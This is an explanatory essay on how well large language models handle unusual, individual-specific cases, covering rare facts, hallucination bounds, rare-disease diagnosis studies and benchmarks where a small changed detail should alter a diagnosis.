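# Can Large Language Models Handle Idiosyncratic, Individual-Specific Cases?

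## What makes a case individual-specific

A case is individual-specific when the right answer depends on facts about the person or situation that do not follow from the groups that person or situation belongs to, such as "men over sixty" or "first-time tenants". Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People ask them about problems in their own lives, such as a rash, a lease or a brother who has stopped calling. Many of these questions are not individual-specific, because one good answer suits nearly everybody who asks.

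A language model trained mostly on ordinary cases may give everyone the ordinary answer. Whether it does depends on how it was trained and what other information it has when someone asks a question.

### Where a model's information comes from

In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers split a huge collection of documents into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They then adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that at each point in a document the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty at each point is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the model gives the actual next token a very low probability. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, pretrained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens.

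If a model could represent any function at all, the lowest possible penalty would come from simple counting, as Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, explains:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{times the context occurs followed by that token}}{\text{times the context occurs}}$$

A program that did exactly this would be a pure memoriser, and almost nobody could use it. Even a string of 20 tokens is unlikely to occur twice in the training text, so a question of a few sentences that includes the asker's own details will hardly ever have an entry in the table of counts. Prompts are normally new in this literal sense, and real models handle them differently. Izzo compared the counts with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights, on a sample that deliberately over-represented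 repeated strings. The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly for about a fifth of the sample, and for the rest the match ranged from close to very poor. So the weights hold some memorised text and many general patterns, and those patterns produce sensible replies to questions that nobody has typed before.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a chosen set of examples. They usually also use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's outputs and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. These later phases turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions and follows instructions.

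A model gets its information from its weights and its prompt. The prompt includes the question, the earlier conversation, any attached documents, and any text that a search tool has fetched. (*Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey, counts fetched text as a separate source, but it also reaches the model through the prompt.) The weights contain next to nothing about a private person who has not published much writing, so facts about that person have to come from the prompt. Prompts can now be very long. DeepSeek's V4 models accept a million tokens, more than the length of *War and Peace*.

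How well a model can use a fact also depends on whether the fact is in its fine-tuning data or in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that each named an invented celebrity and then described them. When they tested whether the model could pick out the name from the description, its accuracy was close to zero, but it was close to perfect when they put the whole set of sentences in the prompt instead. The gap was smaller on some of their other tests, and they could largely close it by adding worked-out inferences to the training examples. Still, the result favours putting facts about a person in the prompt.

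A fact in the prompt may not affect the answer. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often disregard supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) measured how much of each answer followed from the supplied text, and found the lowest share among reasoning models, which work through a problem in several steps before answering. This finding applies to the models of mid-2025 and does not show whether their answers were correct.

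### Four ways to be unusual

Perhaps a few hundred people know whether the ferry to a small island runs on Sunday evenings in February. This is a rare fact, part of the long tail of facts, situations and people that each appear rarely in the training data. To answer correctly, a model needs the fact itself, either in its weights or in the prompt, and reasoning is a poor substitute. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) supports this with an experiment that traced which pretraining documents most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different for each question and often contained the answer.

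Some unusual cases are difficult because they closely resemble common ones. Suppose a lodger asks how much notice her landlord must give before evicting her, and mentions halfway through that the landlord lives in the flat too. Almost everything else in her question matches what ordinary tenants ask, but in many places that one detail puts her under different rules, so a correct answer has to give it more weight than all the familiar details. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested how much familiarity affects OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, using simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whatever the message, but o1's accuracy was 92% when the hidden message was the most probable sort of text and 47% when it was the least probable. Models have improved enormously since o1, so those figures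 are out of date, but the same bias toward the probable could still lead a model to give the lodger an ordinary tenant's answer.

Suppose two retired teachers are both 67 and widowed, live on the same street and vote the same way. Each woman's family is planning a surprise party, which would delight one of them and mortify the other. More text about retired teachers can't help predict which one would be delighted, because it applies equally to both. This kind of case is unusual because the person differs from others who fit the same description, so a correct answer requires information about the woman herself, such as how she behaved at the last party someone threw for her. A digital twin, which is a language model given detailed data about one real person to predict that person's answers, is an attempt to provide this information. Neither woman has to be odd, since even someone who seems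 entirely average can be impossible to predict from a description.

The last example is a restaurant owner in March 2020 who has to decide how much food to order for April, the first full month of a lockdown. Neither her books nor her competitors' contain such a month, so the situation is unprecedented for her, as it is for any model whose training data stopped in 2019. Like almost any new situation, though, it has familiar parts. She knows how long fish keeps and which regulars live within walking distance, and she can read the new regulations. A correct answer requires these facts and a sound way to combine them. A second finding of the tracing experiment is encouraging here. When the models worked on simple mathematical problems, a document often had a similar influence on many different questions of one type, and such documents tended to demonstrate a method. A method can carry over to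 a problem whose answer nobody has written down, but methods for running a restaurant may not carry over as well as methods for finding a slope.

A case can be unusual in several of these ways at once. A patient with a rare disease may also differ from others who have it, and a model could recite everything known about the disease and still recommend a treatment this patient would hate.

### The broken leg

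In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a single fact that overrides a good rule. Suppose a formula that has been accurate in the past uses age, habits and the day of the week to predict whether someone will go to the cinema. It gives one man a 90% chance, based on men like him. But he has just broken his leg, and anybody who knows that can predict that he will stay at home.

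The formula has made no mistake in its own terms. Its 90% describes men with his age and habits on a Friday. Once the leg is part of the description, the relevant group is men with his age and habits *and a broken leg*, and almost none of them go:

$$P(\text{goes} \mid \text{age, habits, Friday}) = 0.9 \qquad P(\text{goes} \mid \text{age, habits, Friday, broken leg}) \approx 0$$

Thousands of observations of men with healthy legs don't help estimate the second number, so one fact can override a rule supported by all that evidence.

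The formula's average accuracy does not reveal this. If 1,000 men fit the description, one of them has a broken leg, and nine in ten of the others go, the formula's prediction that everybody will go is correct for roughly 899 of them. Somebody who also knew about the leg would be correct for roughly 900. That improvement of a tenth of a percentage point is too small for any ordinary test to detect, but it makes the prediction right for the man with the broken leg.

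A statistician could add a column for broken legs, but would then need columns for burst pipes, funerals, and so on without end. Each column would be blank for nearly everybody, so the data would contain too few cases to estimate its effect. Taken together, though, such events are common. They also occur in business. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives a supply shortage and a planned promotion as examples of information that a sales forecaster may have and a statistical model may lack.

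A language model seems like a natural remedy because its prompt has no fixed columns. The user can type that the man broke his leg on Tuesday, and the model has been trained on plenty of text about what people with broken legs do. But somebody still has to supply the fact, and the model has to give it neither too much weight nor too little. Meehl's book is famous mainly for the opposite lesson, that formulas tend to predict better than experts. *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes this as the upshot of a century of evidence. A person or model that treats every colourful detail as a broken leg will do worse than the formula.

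### Interpolation and extrapolation

Two older machine learning terms, interpolation and extrapolation, help describe the fear that a model will fail on unusual cases. A model interpolates when it predicts for a new input within the range of its training examples, and extrapolates when the input lies outside that range. For example, temperature readings at noon and two o'clock support a good guess about the temperature at one o'clock, but not at midnight. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the prevailing folk theory that neural networks, which include language models, interpolate well and extrapolate badly. If that were true, and if there were a clear test for which of the two a question requires, we could use the test to know whether to trust a model's answer.

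The standard test treats each training example as a list of numbers, and so as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, which can be pictured as the region inside a sheet of cling film stretched tight around them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside counts as extrapolation.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this test gives the same verdict nearly every time. The reason is easiest to see with people and measurements. Measure 1,000 people on one trait, and the chance that the next person falls outside the range of the first 1,000 is about 0.2%. Measure them on 1,000 unrelated traits, and the chance that the next person stays within the range on every single one is only about 14%. The hull is a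 much smaller region than that, since it excludes unusual combinations as well as unusual values. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that puts the number of training examples needed to keep new points inside the hull at about

$$N \approx \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

At 100 dimensions that is already about 11 trillion examples. At 2,560 dimensions, the width of one of the mid-sized Pythia models, the number has more than 380 digits. The theorem holds exactly only in the limit and only for such idealised data, so the paper also reports a test on real images. A network trained to recognise objects in photographs represented each image with 512 numbers, of which only a few, chosen at random, were kept. With 10 numbers kept, at least 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 kept, the share was between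 0% and 14%, depending on the image collection. Since networks of this kind classify new images very well, nearly all of their successes happen outside the hull.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) objects that the 512 numbers are the wrong space to examine. Images may fill only a thin, curved surface within that space, and a few coordinates may be enough to locate an image on it. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the internal activity of several small image classifiers into 8 coordinates or fewer with hardly any loss of accuracy, and nearly all the test images were inside the hull in that compressed space. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, and I see no conflict either.

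Almost every input counts as extrapolation under one definition and as interpolation under the other, so neither definition can separate easy cases from hard ones. Balestriero and colleagues reached much the same conclusion and called for better geometric definitions.

Distance from the training data looks more promising. Bonnasse-Gahot found that a network was more likely to misclassify a test image the further it lay from its nearest training example, while whether the image fell inside the hull was an unreliable guide. But these were small networks classifying digits and objects, and distance does not carry over well to the cases above. The lodger's question is dangerous because it is so close to thousands of ordinary tenants' questions. The two retired teachers have identical descriptions, so the distance between them is zero.

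A toy experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus, which Freeborn retells, points to a better definition. Marcus trained a small network to copy its input, using only even numbers. It copied other nearby even numbers correctly but produced nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, inside the hull, but in binary it falls outside, because every even number ends in 0 and 7 ends in 1. Whether 7 is inside the hull therefore depends on the notation. In either notation, the even numbers leave the correct output for 7 open, because "copy the input" and "round down to the nearest even number" both fit all of them.

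From here on, extrapolation means answering correctly when the training examples alone do not settle the answer. If the ferry timetable is in the training data, answering from it is recall, however rare the fact. The lodger's question may not need extrapolation either, if the training data include the rule for lodgers; the difficulty is applying that rule instead of the more common one. The restaurant owner's question and the question about the surprise party do need extrapolation. For the surprise party, the missing information has to come from the woman's own history, because reasoning alone will not produce it.

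Whether a language model can handle unusual cases depends as much on the information it is given and whom it is compared with as on the model itself. A model with ten years of a woman's letters in its prompt may predict her better than a stranger could but worse than her sister could. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes a related distinction between comparisons in which the human and the model have the same information and those in which each may have something the other lacks. Meehl's result does not automatically extend to the second kind, and Recht adds that the result requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Any evidence of reliability should therefore be interpreted in light of the kind of unusual case, the information supplied, and the comparison made.

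## Rare facts and rare diseases

The winter ferry timetable may appear once in a model's training data, or never. If it appears once, pretraining has one chance to adjust the weights toward it, and if it never appears there is no chance at all. Nobody can list everything that the data leave out, but it is possible to estimate how much they leave out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used such an estimate to derive a minimum error rate for base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining and nothing else. (To hallucinate, in this field, is to produce a plausible falsehood.)

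### Estimating what the data leave out

Suppose 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird is a species new to her list is about 20%, according to an estimate that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Many one-off sightings suggest that she has yet to see many species.

The same reasoning works for facts. Treat each statement about somebody's birthday as a random draw that concerns person $i$ with probability $p_i$. After $N$ draws, the data still lack person $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)^N$. The missing mass is the chance that the next statement concerns somebody the data lack, and on average it equals

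$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N}$$

Nobody can calculate this sum directly, because it depends on people who have not turned up yet. But the data contain person $i$ exactly once with probability $N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Adding this up over everybody and dividing by $N$ gives the expected share of statements that concern people who appear only once:

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The two sums differ by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, which is practically 1 for anyone obscure. So anyone with the data can count what Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate and use it to estimate the other quantity, which nobody can observe. The singleton rate only indicates how much else is missing from the data. The singletons are not themselves the expected errors, since a model may have memorised every one of them.

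### From missing facts to wrong answers

Take 1,000 statements about birthdays, of which 200 concern people who appear only once. Einstein's birthday may come up dozens of times, and somebody else's only in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%, so about one in five further statements will concern a person whose birthday the data lack. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the best available guess for such a person is right one time in 365. If a model always names a date, and perfectly remembers every birthday in its data, its error rate on new draws is about

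$$0.20 \times \frac{364}{365} \approx 19.9\%$$

Any lapse of memory comes on top of that.

The theorem that Kalai and colleagues prove also covers data in which the reply is sometimes "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible ones. Then, whatever the training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

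Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving a minimum of 18% before accounting for $\delta$. With one million examples, the minimum falls below 8% because chance has a larger effect in small samples.

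The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to its favoured answers and how often those answers occur in the data. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because that reply is much rarer in the data, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities of the favoured answers up or down would reduce the penalty that pretraining minimises. In line with this, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

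Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false. It mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones and accepts only those to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. The proof shows that a calibrated model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. If a birthday is missing from the training data, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. If it rejects every date, it misclassifies all the true statements, which are half of the mixture. Its classification error rate is then 50%, so its error rate when generating such birthdays is about 100%.

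### What the argument assumes

The theorem applies to facts that follow no pattern. In an earlier version of the argument, from 2024, Kalai and Santosh Vempala called these facts arbitrary and contrasted them with systematic facts, which follow from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact and the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754 as an example of a systematic one. A model can get the inequality right without having seen it, so counting singletons sets no minimum error rate for systematic facts.

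It also matters that the model keeps answering. A program that holds a database of known answers and says "I don't know" to everything else never errs, which is why Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only for base models. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination. They look at how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. If true statements are rare and nothing in the data makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not. The database program avoids this because it gives only the answers it has stored. Das and Srivastava also show that more training data alone cannot solve the problem as long as the model still goes beyond that data. One of the 2024 results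 had left some hope that it could, because that result weakened as the data grew.

The third assumption is that the model cannot look anything up. If a search tool finds the obituary, the birthday is in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to have learned it in pretraining. When the search finds nothing, the model may still guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. They also assume that people ask about topics in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Someone with an unusual problem probably asks about obscure topics more often, which would raise the error rate.

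The most interesting change to the theory in 2026 concerns facts that are neither arbitrary nor fully determined by a rule. If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, no model could discover anything, as Uzunoglu and colleagues observe. They therefore add a band of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When a model draws on this band, the ratio of new truths to new falsehoods satisfies

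$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\leq\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery. To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and varied the share of training facts that appeared only once. Models trained with a larger share of these singletons made more correct discoveries. The same statistic that predicts a model's errors about birthdays can also predict its successes at chemistry, depending on how much the known facts reveal about the unknown ones. Predicting what a person would like for dinner is probably more like the chemistry task, because the person's known preferences offer clues.

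### What models remember, and when they guess

Early evidence on rare facts was discouraging. In 2023 two teams, one led by Nikhil Kandpal and the other by Alex Mallen, reported that language models answered questions about well-documented subjects much better than questions about obscure ones. In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman had explained why a learner benefits from memorising rare examples. Many kinds of rare case appear only once in training, but similar cases keep turning up later, and a learner that ignores every one-off example as noise will get them wrong.

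Pretraining makes it difficult for a model to memorise rare facts. According to a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a fact's average effect on the model's weights is proportional to how often the fact occurs, and later updates from common material can overwrite that effect. The model can often reduce its training error by learning what is usual instead, such as that somebody born in eighteenth-century France was probably a peasant.

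Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a simple form of this fallback inside open models with 0.4 billion to 405 billion weights. They split each prediction into two parts:

$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{context}) \;\propto\; (\text{frequency of the token in the training text})^{\lambda} \times (\text{evidence from the context})$$

When $\lambda$ is large, the model leans toward common words whatever the context. $\lambda$ is smaller after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after "In this world, we can find the", and it falls as a coherent passage goes on. It also tends to be lower in larger models. Although this result is about words rather than facts, it fits the pattern of vague prompts getting generic answers.

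More recent models have stored far more than the early results suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could also answer ordinary questions about it, phrased two ways and asked in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet frontier models failed to recall roughly 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first.

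Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Letting it reason first raised recall by 11 points for the popular facts and 20 for the rare ones. A model may therefore have stored a rare fact but need to reason before it can recall it. Even the subjects of little-read Wikipedia pages are better documented than most private lives, so we can infer little from these results about facts that appeared once on a parish website.

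A model that lacks a fact or cannot recall it can either admit this or guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess. The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In posts about new models, the company reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

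These rates do not give the share of all answers that are wrong, but that share can be calculated by combining them with the company's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon must therefore have been right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%. Opus must have been right more often, on about 65%, but also wrong more than three times as often, on 17%.

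Differences this large between leading models suggest that guessing now depends heavily on choices made after pretraining. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the first version of the test in late 2025, so Google appears to have changed its models' behaviour substantially within a year, even allowing for a change in the questions. Developers have had little incentive to discourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would outscore an equally knowledgeable one that did not. A model that admits ignorance may still be unsafe to rely on.

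### Diagnosing rare diseases

Medicine offers a test of whether models always fail on whatever is rare. A rare disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000, but there are more than 7,000 such diseases, and together they affect over 300 million people. Patients often wait more than five years for a diagnosis. Early results were discouraging. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found language models less accurate than traditional diagnostic software.

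The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme, takes on some of the hardest cases to diagnose. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) selected 90 of its patients who had been diagnosed, after a median of 7.6 years. They gave two models the clinical summary from each patient's intake and asked for a ranked list of specific genetic diseases, then a list of non-genetic ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the correct disease for 13.3% of the patients, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, for 10.0%. The network's physicians had reached the diagnosis through clinical review for 5.6%.

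That is twelve, nine and five patients. Only GPT-4o's lead over the physicians was statistically significant, and a model got credit if the disease was anywhere on its list, which is easier than giving a single correct diagnosis. Both models missed the great majority of cases. However, they had only a summary and what they had learned in training, and both are now well behind the best models.

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system from Shanghai that gives a language model access to outside sources. DeepRare first translates the doctor's notes into a standard vocabulary of symptoms. It then searches the medical literature and a database of earlier patients for similar cases, and runs existing diagnostic software. A central model, by default DeepSeek-V3, uses all this to draft a list of candidate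 diseases. DeepRare looks up each candidate, checks it against the patient's symptoms, and searches again if it rules them all out. It then produces a ranked list of diseases with references.

GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 26% of public test cases on its own, and in 55% as the central model of DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 27% to 57%. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from DeepRare's searching, tools and checking. In the *Nature* version of the study (2026), the tests cover 2,919 diseases in total.

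Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases, on 163 cases from a Shanghai hospital. DeepRare and the physicians received only a list of standardised symptoms for each case, and the physicians could use search engines and reference works but no AI. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of cases, and the physicians did so in 54.6%. A physician who could examine the patient and ask questions would presumably do better, so the result shows only that DeepRare is better at diagnosing from a list of symptoms.

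With good access to the literature, DeepRare's main problem was no longer a lack of knowledge about rare diseases. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was not among its top five diagnoses. They attributed only 2.5% of these errors to false facts in the reasoning and another 2.5% to misuse of the retrieved evidence. In 41% of cases, the system had given the wrong weight to the patient's symptoms, and in 38.5% it had chosen a disease that closely resembles the correct one.

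In a third study, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used a model to re-examine 376 cases that earlier genetic analysis had left unsolved. The study appeared in *NEJM AI*, and OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes it. For each case, the researchers gave a list of symptoms and a table of the patient's genetic variants, usually with data from both parents, to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI reasoning model that searches the web. They asked it to propose a genetic cause and set out the evidence. At least two researchers reviewed each proposal, and a diagnosis counted only after a certified laboratory had confirmed it.

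This process led to 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. Eleven were new. Other doctors had already made the other seven, but the research team's records did not show them. In one case the model identified a missing piece of chromosome 22 from a run of poor-quality readings, although the table did not list the deletion. Further sequencing confirmed it. The team did not record how much time the reviewers spent on false leads, and it did not have a comparison group of specialists reread the same files without AI. OpenAI says other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also solve a single-digit percentage.

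*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 sets of results from 15 studies, including DeepRare's. Systems with search, additional tools or fine-tuning ranked the correct disease first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models alone. But in 18 of the 19 sets, the test cases might have been in the models' training data, and no study had followed new patients forward in time. Accuracy was 52% on a benchmark where 29% of the diseases affected fewer than one person in a million, and 22% on another where 53% did. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but rare diseases are probably still harder to diagnose than common ones, though models get many of them right.

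### Rare but documented

In that review, MINT, a model fine-tuned to diagnose rare diseases, was correct for 47.6% of cases when the disease had been in its fine-tuning data and 7.0% when it had not. On the unfamiliar diseases, a system that searched for information was correct for 13.8% of cases, about twice MINT's rate. That is still low, but fine-tuning helped mainly with the diseases it covered, while a search tool can find information on any disease that somebody has described.

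Diagnosis needs information about the patient as well as the disease. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models on 28 cases of a common lung disease and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disorder that inflames cartilage. The models saw the medical history first and the examination and test results later. On the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% to 71% once it had the results, while accuracy on the lung disease was high from the start. A typical history is enough to suggest a common disease, but for the rare one the models needed findings from the patient that a doctor had to have looked for and recorded.

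Kyra, one of the patients in the *NEJM AI* study, first showed muscle weakness in a karate class when she was nine, and learned the cause about a week before she turned 28. Doctors know little about the long-term course of her condition because it is so rare. But her genome was on file and researchers had already linked the affected gene to disease, so the difficulty was in connecting the two.

The retired teacher who would hate a surprise party may be much less unusual than Kyra, but her case can be harder for a model because no journal describes how she feels about being the centre of attention. Other facts about her may shift the odds, as they do for the plausible candidates in Uzunoglu's theory. But if the only record of how she reacted to her last surprise is her sister's memory, the model has no access to it until her sister types it in.

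## Unusual cases that resemble common ones

Even after the sister types in what happened at the last party, the model may answer as if she hadn't. It may also ignore the lodger's statement that the landlord lives in the flat.

Psychologists call the human version of this mistake the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks the right one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with three jars. In each of the early puzzles, people could get the right amount by filling the second jar and pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. Then Luchins gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and asked for 25. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42. Filling the first jar and pouring off 3 gives 25, but many people who had practised the longer method failed to find this solution.

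### One changed line in a patient's history

A 22-year-old man has a sudden, stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his blood oxygen is low. He smokes, a family member once had a collapsed lung, and he has had one himself. The most likely diagnosis is another collapsed lung. If he had previously had a blood clot in a deep vein instead, the better diagnosis would be a pulmonary embolism, in which such a clot breaks loose and lodges in the lungs, causing much the same symptoms. A language model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both cases.

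The two versions of this man come from a test of 5,383 such pairs, covering 49 diseases, that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *MedEinst*. They started with 226,814 computer-generated patients from an existing dataset, which gives each patient a probability for every candidate disease. They kept only patients for whom the probabilities of the correct disease and its closest rival differed by less than half a percentage point. A language model turned each patient's data into a first-person account, the control case. It then identified the details that distinguish the two diseases and replaced them with details typical of the rival, leaving the rest unchanged. The rival is the correct diagnosis in this second version, the trap case.

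GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every pair, and a pair stayed in the test if at least two agreed that the trap case pointed to the rival. Four physicians, each with more than eight years' experience, then checked 1,500 pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether both patients were plausible and whether the edit was as small as possible. They approved 96.1%, and Chen and colleagues revised or dropped the rest. Some answers are still less clear-cut than the scoring implies. An earlier clot makes an embolism much more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung, so a doctor would order a scan.

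Baseline accuracy is the share of control cases that a model diagnoses correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gets both cases right. The main measure is the bias trap rate:

$$\text{bias trap rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with the control right and the same diagnosis repeated on the trap}}{\text{pairs with the control right}}$$

GPT-5 had a baseline accuracy of 54.30%, a robust accuracy of 15.78% and a bias trap rate of 51.87%. It therefore solved the trap in about 29% of the pairs whose control it had solved (15.78 / 54.30). It repeated the control's diagnosis in 52% of those pairs, nearly twice as often, and named a third disease in the remaining 19%.

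Chen and colleagues also examined the reasoning GPT-5 wrote before answering. In about 35% of its errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive evidence. In 43% it mentioned the evidence but made too little use of it, and in 22% it explained the evidence away, sometimes by inventing a mechanism that would fit the old diagnosis. GPT-5 classified the errors itself, but human experts checked a subset and largely agreed. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches an answer, but if these shares are roughly right, most of the errors happened after the model had registered the decisive evidence.

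### Are stronger models easier to trap?

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models learn the usual patterns so well that they become less likely to revise a first impression. Of the models tested on their own, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest baseline accuracy, and both fell for more than half the traps. The other models' results fit this conclusion poorly. The last three columns of the table below group the controls each model solved by its response to the matching trap. I calculated the shares from the published accuracies, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

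| Model | Controls solved (%) | Trap solved (%) | Old diagnosis repeated (%) | Third diagnosis given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 16 | 66 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 29 | 43 | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 29 | 43 | 27 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15 | 21 | 37 | 42 |

Baichuan-M2 solved fewer controls than GPT-5 but had the highest trap rate of all. Lingshu-7B had the lowest trap rate in this table, mostly because it often gave a third answer, and it got both cases right in only 3% of pairs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the same share of traps. Their trap rates differ only because they gave different wrong answers, which is a weak basis for calling one of them more biased.

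The way Chen and colleagues selected the cases makes the trap rate hard to interpret. A doctor who correctly narrowed every case down to the two candidate diseases and then tossed a coin would get half the controls right. On half of the matching traps, the coin would give the same disease again. Her trap rate would be 50%, about the same as GPT-5's, even though no familiar answer had kept her from the right one. A doctor who always named whichever of the two diseases she thought of first would solve a control only when that disease happened to be correct, and would then fail every matching trap. So a high rate may mean that a model cannot tell two similar diseases apart, even when it has solved the control. Models do much better on less finely balanced cases. In *KlinikeBench*, a 2026 test with simulated patients, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each reached the right diagnosis 90.7% of the time.

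A smaller test with newer models is more direct evidence against the claim, because the stronger models were less easily trapped. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians write 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, changing as few details as they could to alter the diagnosis. Any wrong answer on the changed case counted as a failure. This rule is stricter than Chen's, and under it GPT-5's failure rate on Chen's test would be 71%. GLM-5, the weakest model on the unchanged cases, failed 50.4% of the changed cases whose originals it had solved. The two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, still failed 25.6% and 25.8%.

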